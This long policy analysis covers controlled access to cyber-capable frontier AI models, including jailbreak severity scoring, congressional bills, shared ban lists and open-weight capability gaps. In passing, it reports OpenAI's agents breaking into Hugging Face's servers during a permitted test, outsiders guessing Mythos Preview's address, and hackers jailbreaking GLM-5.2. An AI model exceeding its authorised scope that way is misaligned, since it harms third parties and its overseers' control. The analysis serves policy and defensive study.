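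Anthropic modelled its proposal on CVSS, a 0-to-10 severity scale for software flaws, and Resilient Cyber draws a warning from how CVSS was used. Federal agencies used the scores for years to decide which flaws to repair first, although research found that severity alone was about as useful as picking flaws at random. The scores left out whether attackers were using a flaw and whether they could reach the affected computer. Similarly, a jailbreak matters much more in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's chatbot.

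The scale has moved from Anthropic towards the wider industry since June. Anthropic published the draft levels in early July, along with a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was proposing a CVSS-style rating system.

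The Forum's member companies would still be grading failures of their own products. Outside testers already complain about this. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to his organisation's reports but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for fixes and don't guarantee action. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body with broader membership, such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own AI scoring system. Resilient Cyber's author helped found that project. The June executive order predates the scale, so officials have no published duty to consult a score before they restrict another model.

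### What the bills in Congress would settle

Three proposals for regulating leading AI models were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. This would give officials a clearer power to stop a release than they had under the export rules they used in June. But the proposals mainly concern developers and models, and would leave most questions about users unanswered.

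The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) has the longest history. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that they took it from a 269-page discussion draft that was only seven weeks old. As introduced, it would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan has since revised it, and Transformer says the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a standard, a company could argue that its failure rate was acceptable even if an auditor reported that its identity checks often failed.

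Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement could indirectly affect users if the regulator approved a model only for vetted customers. Unless the regulator also specified who qualified, the developer would continue to write the rules for access.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see how each company handles applications and removals. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server while doing a permitted test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The liability rule is poorly suited to cases where an approved user deliberately asks for the attack, which is the main risk in a trusted access programme. Most of the draft's measures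 would start 18 months after it became law, so a law passed in January 2027 would do little before July 2028.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments agree on a common baseline for know-your-customer checks on people who seek large amounts of computing power or elevated access to high-risk capabilities. The baseline would specify when to investigate a customer more closely, and set minimum requirements for verifying customers and their owners, monitoring them, keeping records and sharing information. A common rule would suit Microsoft, which can afford a compliance department and would like its competitors to have the same expense. But it would also stop customers from avoiding scrutiny by choosing the provider with the weakest checks.

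#### Limits on the government's own power

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and wants Congress to create that power openly. Any restriction would come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to override it. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority the government used, and would also cover open-weight models. To show the danger of choosing trusted partners in secret, the think tank imagines a White House that includes the Republican National Committee before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee.

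Disclosure would probably have helped most in June, because outside experts could have examined the government's reasons while the models were still offline. Judicial review would fill a larger legal gap. The 2018 export-control act exempts decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a company is left mainly with claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A right to sue would do little if the hearing came after the restriction had ended, as might have happened with an 18-day suspension. A statute should therefore also require a first hearing within a few days.

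A congressional override would be weaker than it sounds. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can cancel executive action only by passing a measure that the president may veto, and overcoming a veto takes two thirds of both houses. A more effective check would be for each restriction to expire after, say, 30 days unless a court or Congress extends it.

### The institutions that are missing

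A user approved by one AI provider has no credential to take to another. Anthropic's approval doesn't even carry over between two accounts of the same company, because Anthropic's chat and API platforms treat them as separate organisations. If 2,000 testing firms each apply to four providers, the providers conduct 8,000 reviews of the same firms. The nearest working model is in genetics, where the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health maintains a "passport" standard that lets databases recognise digital statements about a researcher's affiliation and existing permissions. The obstacle for AI companies is responsibility. A provider that relies on a competitor's check will want to know who pays if the check was wrong, and how quickly it will hear that the competitor has withdrawn approval. A stolen shared credential could also give access to several companies' models.

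Accredited verifiers could issue such credentials. FedRAMP, the US programme for approving government cloud services, already uses accredited private assessors, and Anthropic accepts that accreditation as evidence about a testing firm. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent AI oversight, argues that verifiers of AI developers should compete in a market and answer for real-world outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that such a market would have to be built from scratch to serve roughly five leading companies, and that government assessors might be faster and more independent. But private verifiers seem more practical for the thousands of laboratories and security firms that want access. They would still need safeguards against the usual conflict of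 interest, in which applicants choose and pay whichever verifier is most likely to approve them.

A shared ban list would prevent users banned by one provider from applying to another. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that the system was working among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is a start, but warnings about threats are easier to share than accusations against named customers. ChexSystems is a closer model for sharing such accusations. American banks report people to it after closing their accounts for misuse, and other banks check its records before opening an account.

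Antitrust law limits what AI companies can do with such a list. If competitors agree not to serve someone, a court may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. In 1925, however, the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to exchange information that helped them avoid fraudulent contracts. It is therefore safer for companies to share facts and each make their own decision. A rule that every company must ban a listed customer would be much riskier, particularly if the customer were a start-up building a rival model. Congress could remove some of the doubt by giving AI companies a protection like the one banks have when they share suspicions of money laundering.

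Privacy law also limits shared lists of banned users. European data protection rules restrict private records of people's criminal offences. In the United States, a shared list might fall under the credit-reporting law that governs ChexSystems, and that law gives people a right to see and dispute their records. People need such rights because matching produces mistakes. If a provider has 10 million verified customers, and one innocent customer in 20,000 shares a name and birth date with someone on the list, the provider will flag 500 innocent people. If 100 banned users also reapply under their own names, 500 of the 600 matches will be wrong.

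Those 500 people would need to be able to appeal to someone other than the company that flagged them. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users of online platforms can take a dispute over a suspended account to a certified independent body, normally at little or no cost. The platform has to engage with the case but isn't bound by the decision. AI providers could accept similar review by contract. They would worry about revealing how they detect abuse, and about being blamed if a reviewer restored an attacker's access. A vetted reviewer could examine the evidence in confidence and give the applicant a summary. During the appeal, the provider could withhold the most dangerous permissions and leave ordinary access on.

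The closest precedent for incident reporting is a California law. Since January 2026, it has required developers of leading models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The obstacle is the law's definition of an incident. It covers matters such as the theft of model weights that leads to injury, so the reported intrusion into Mythos Preview through a contractor probably wouldn't have counted, even though other providers could learn from that sort of failure. Microsoft proposes compulsory reporting of defined critical incidents and separate, protected sharing of near misses. Similarly, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

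Nobody has settled who should pay when controlled access fails. A victim might blame the developer that approved the user, the laboratory that lost the login or the thief who used it, and may have trouble proving that the model's answer contributed to the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a blueprint that would make developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, and found that it offered only a principle, not a standard a court could apply. Nuclear power offers a working model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US reactor operators carry private insurance and all contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, so victims don't depend on one company's wealth. Insurers would find AI risks harder to price because they have few past losses to study. Military use needs separate treatment, since *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026)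 warns that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons could shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have foreseen.

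## Whether open models and narrow selection undermine controlled access

Vetting users carefully may achieve little if anyone can download a model that is nearly as good. A developer can also choose its users so narrowly that the people who most need protection get none. Narrow selection also gives the people it excludes a reason to use open models.

### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the gap as a length of time, by finding when a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) first reached an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made a similar comparison on 3 December. For cybersecurity, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute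 (AISI), reports the institute's own tests, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

| Ability | Date in 2026 | Open models | Time behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | January to May | The most capable ones | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Overall | 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
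| Overall | 3 December | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on its tests open models have been catching up in cybersecurity. Barry's figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that they fell back again. It also dates from a week before the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

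Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public test questions or on material much like them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete. By that estimate, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one.

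An average also hides how unevenly closed models improve. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured, and AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports this caution. The testers gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never wrote an attack that could run code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Including credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to the news site The Decoder.

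Kimi K3 did better against a simulated company network. It completed the full 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, so it resembled a small, poorly protected organisation. Restricting closed models already protects such targets less than the average gap suggests.

### What open-weight developers have tried

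Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released model kept about 48 of the 57 percentage points that the new training could have added. This is consistent with hacking skill coming largely from general skill at coding and reasoning, as Anthropic says it did in Mythos Preview.

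Attackers can also use other open models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. If Moonshot had published the uncut version of K3.1 Pro, the best score among these open models would have been 90.5%, so the cut lowered the best score available to attackers by 4.8 points, about half the 9.5 points it took off K3.1 Pro's own score. Attackers could try to restore the lost ability by training K3.1 Pro on public hacking material, much as researchers restored some of Evo 2's missing knowledge of viruses. The cut still seems worth making, because it apparently did little harm to honest users. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

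Z.ai, another Chinese developer, restricted access to a model temporarily. In August it trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, and the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and meanwhile let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the permanent registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Glasswing's first months, maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, so Z.ai's partners had time to fix a few urgent problems but not to clear a backlog.

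Some open models are too large for most people to run at home. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the weights alone need 1.5 terabytes of memory, so most users have to rent servers or use a hosted version, and the companies providing these services could check their customers. But GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, needs about 160 gigabytes, which fits on a single well-equipped server.

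Price and refusals are not much of an obstacle to attackers who use open models. AISI estimated that one long attack attempt cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. When V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again a few times. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2.

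### What the replication studies supplied in advance

Several studies have tested whether small or open models can match what restricted models achieved. The results depend on how much of the work the testers had already done.

In April AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, gave other models only the pieces of code containing flaws that Mythos Preview had found. All eight models, including one that uses just 3.6 billion parameters at a time, spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Spotting a flaw in an isolated piece of code is far easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 50,000 functions and one of them is dangerous. A model that always recognises the dangerous one, but also wrongly flags 2% of the others, produces about 1,000 false alarms that somebody has to check. The models that matched Fable 5 in the dispute over Amazon's report had a similar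 advantage, because the flaws were already known.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim needed to click only once. The fixes show where the flaws are, but a real attacker would have them too, so this result is better evidence of actual danger than AISLE's.

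Anthropic had earlier run a similar test with Mythos Preview, which built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox patches. The two results aren't directly comparable, but an open model could evidently do the same kind of work within months.

Open models have done less well when they had to do more of the research themselves. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 had relevant skills and was more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, but its vulnerability research never produced a confirmed security impact. So these studies show that open models can recognise and exploit a flaw once someone has pointed to it, but not that they could have found the thousands of unknown flaws that Mythos Preview did.

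### Whether a few months are enough

Supporters of restricted access can accept that open models will catch up. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before everyone has similar abilities. Mozilla is the strongest example. After getting Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

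Mozilla has paid engineers and a browser that updates itself, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers, and maintainers have yet to deal with most of Anthropic's reports. Fixing flaws also creates a risk, as the Firefox test showed, because attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw and target users who haven't installed the fix. *a year to fix security* argues that GLM-5.3 Flash has left Glasswing and Daybreak little time, and that the hard part now is deploying the fixes.

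How much a delay is worth depends on the speed of repair. If an organisation fixes and installs a share *r* of its outstanding flaws each month, then after *m* months it has dealt with

1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

of them. At 10% a month, it has closed 34% after four months and 52% after seven. At 30% a month, it has closed 76% after four months, so a fast organisation gains more from a short delay than a slow one does from a long delay.

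Once an open model matches the restricted model's abilities, researchers could test whether the delay helped. They would run the open model on the software as it stood when the restricted model arrived, and again on the versions people have installed since. If it found nearly as many usable flaws the second time, the delay achieved little. This test is better than counting the flaws found and patched, because those counts don't measure what an attacker could still do. Researchers could also compare later attacks on the early partners' products with attacks on similar products whose makers had no access, though they would have to allow for the partners' larger security budgets.

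Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so a delay there helps only if governments and companies use the time for other protections, such as better screening of DNA orders. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

### Who got Mythos Preview early

Anthropic's April list of about 50 organisations with access to Mythos left out the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model by then, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so an agency with an offensive use for the model had it before one whose job is defence. CISA writes little of the software that needed repair, which partly justifies leaving it out.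 But it also warns hospitals and utilities about dangerous flaws, and the organisations on the list were about to find thousands of them.

The outsiders who reached the model through a contractor's environment belonged to a group on the chat service Discord. They reportedly guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming conventions. For a time, they had access to Mythos Preview that CISA lacked.

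Most of the named partners were very large, but Anthropic didn't publish a full list, so outsiders can't tell how many small firms were included. Axios reported that other organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and by early June more than 200 companies and governments had it. Lobbying favours firms with contacts and time to spare, and a small testing firm without them had to wait until October, when Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants.

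Foreign governments had little early access. AISI tested the model for the British government in April, but to measure the model's dangers rather than to repair Britain's systems with it. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly gained access in the June expansion, which Anthropic announced ten days before the US order cut foreign nationals off from the model's successor.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

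RUSI argued in June that officials and companies had made access a national security question, and that a small group was now deciding it out of public view. It expected this to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

The paper uses "fragmentation" to mean that every company defines its own tiers, and some security researchers don't understand what access they have. Governments also differ. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, set out publicly, to demand information and evaluate models, while the US order relies on a secret threshold. The companies' later tiers are still fragmented, since Anthropic's lowest tier and OpenAI's Blue tier give a researcher different rights over the newest models.

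Exclusion mainly concerns countries other than the United States. RUSI expects them to build their own models or adopt open ones, as Singapore has done by basing its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen. If they do, restrictions increase demand for models that make those restrictions less effective. However, the evidence that access rules are the cause is weak. One of RUSI's examples, the regional model Latam-GPT, appeared in February, two months before Glasswing. The June order is a better reason for such projects, since it showed that allies could lose a model overnight.

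RUSI considers capture the most serious danger. Without a common standard, each company bargains alone with the government, and a company that officials have already labelled a supply-chain risk can hardly refuse its demands. Close ties to the government may also help a company win contracts. OpenAI's reluctant agreement over GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers fits this account.

RUSI wants companies and governments to publish a few basics first, such as what each kind of access includes, what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must do. Formal standards would follow. It also asks whether 30 days of government access is what a cyber review needs or merely what the parties could agree on. RUSI has a stake in this because it runs a taskforce on access standards, but publishing the basics would take little effort and reveal nothing useful to attackers. RUSI acknowledges that a shared standard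 would still fail if the White House and a few companies wrote it by themselves.

### How far the providers' replies go

Anthropic and OpenAI have since helped reduce exclusion by widening their access tiers, giving away usage credits and offering security products that use strong models without letting customers use them directly. Credits pay for the model but not for an engineer to act on its reports, so they are more useful to a small security firm than to a rural hospital. A finished product suits the hospital better, but the hospital then depends on a supplier that depends on the AI company, and another cut-off like the one in June would affect both.

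None of these measures gives outsiders a say in who qualifies, and a company that admits ten times as many users can still make every decision about access itself.

Defenders excluded from controlled access can use open models instead. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Each point seems right for a different kind of defender, since Hugging Face employs people who can start using a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

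### A proposal to restrict only stronger models

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain try to address both problems by matching access to each model's risk. They propose an open tier of downloadable teaching models, a middle tier for research and business, and a top tier for the most capable models. Top-tier models would stay on controlled servers, where vetted organisations could use them and the operator would keep full records.

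An assessor would place each model in a tier on four separate grounds: its capability, how independently it acts, how dangerous its field of use is, and its declared purpose and safety record. The strictest result decides:

*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>field</sub>, *T*<sub>use and safety</sub>)

A developer therefore couldn't get a dangerous model into the open tier by calling it a teaching aid. The assessor would also check whether the safeguards survive further training. This test is sensible for any open release because researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200.

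Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would assign the tiers. This addresses the complaint about concentrated power better than the companies' own schemes do, although the proposal includes the caveat that restricting the strongest models still leaves them in fewer hands. It doesn't describe an appeals process for users who are refused access.

The strictest-result rule would sometimes restrict harmless systems. Suppose a shop uses a small open model to reorder stock for weeks without supervision. The model has modest skills and works in a safe field, but its independence alone would put it in the top tier, alongside models that can break into well-defended networks.

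The proposal also does not specify how the boundaries between tiers should change over time. If the top tier covers models near the frontier, a model will drop out of it within months, even if nobody has repaired the flaws it can exploit. If the threshold is fixed, open models will keep crossing it as they improve, until the rules allow open release only for weak models. Regulators could instead move a model down a tier once tests show that defenders have dealt with most of the threats it poses.

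Enforcement is the largest difficulty. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak, as LLaMA's did, and that some developers will publish theirs regardless of the rules. Attackers can use the best open model available, so one developer outside the scheme can undo much of what the others achieve. The open models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash all come from China, whose draft export controls exempt technology already released as open source. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights and decided against it.

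A more modest agreement might be easier to reach. Moonshot and Z.ai have already accepted some restraint without any such scheme. The leading open-weight developers could all extend Z.ai's two-week delay to three months and share their models with defenders in the meantime. They could still publish the weights afterwards, and defenders would get about six times as long to prepare.
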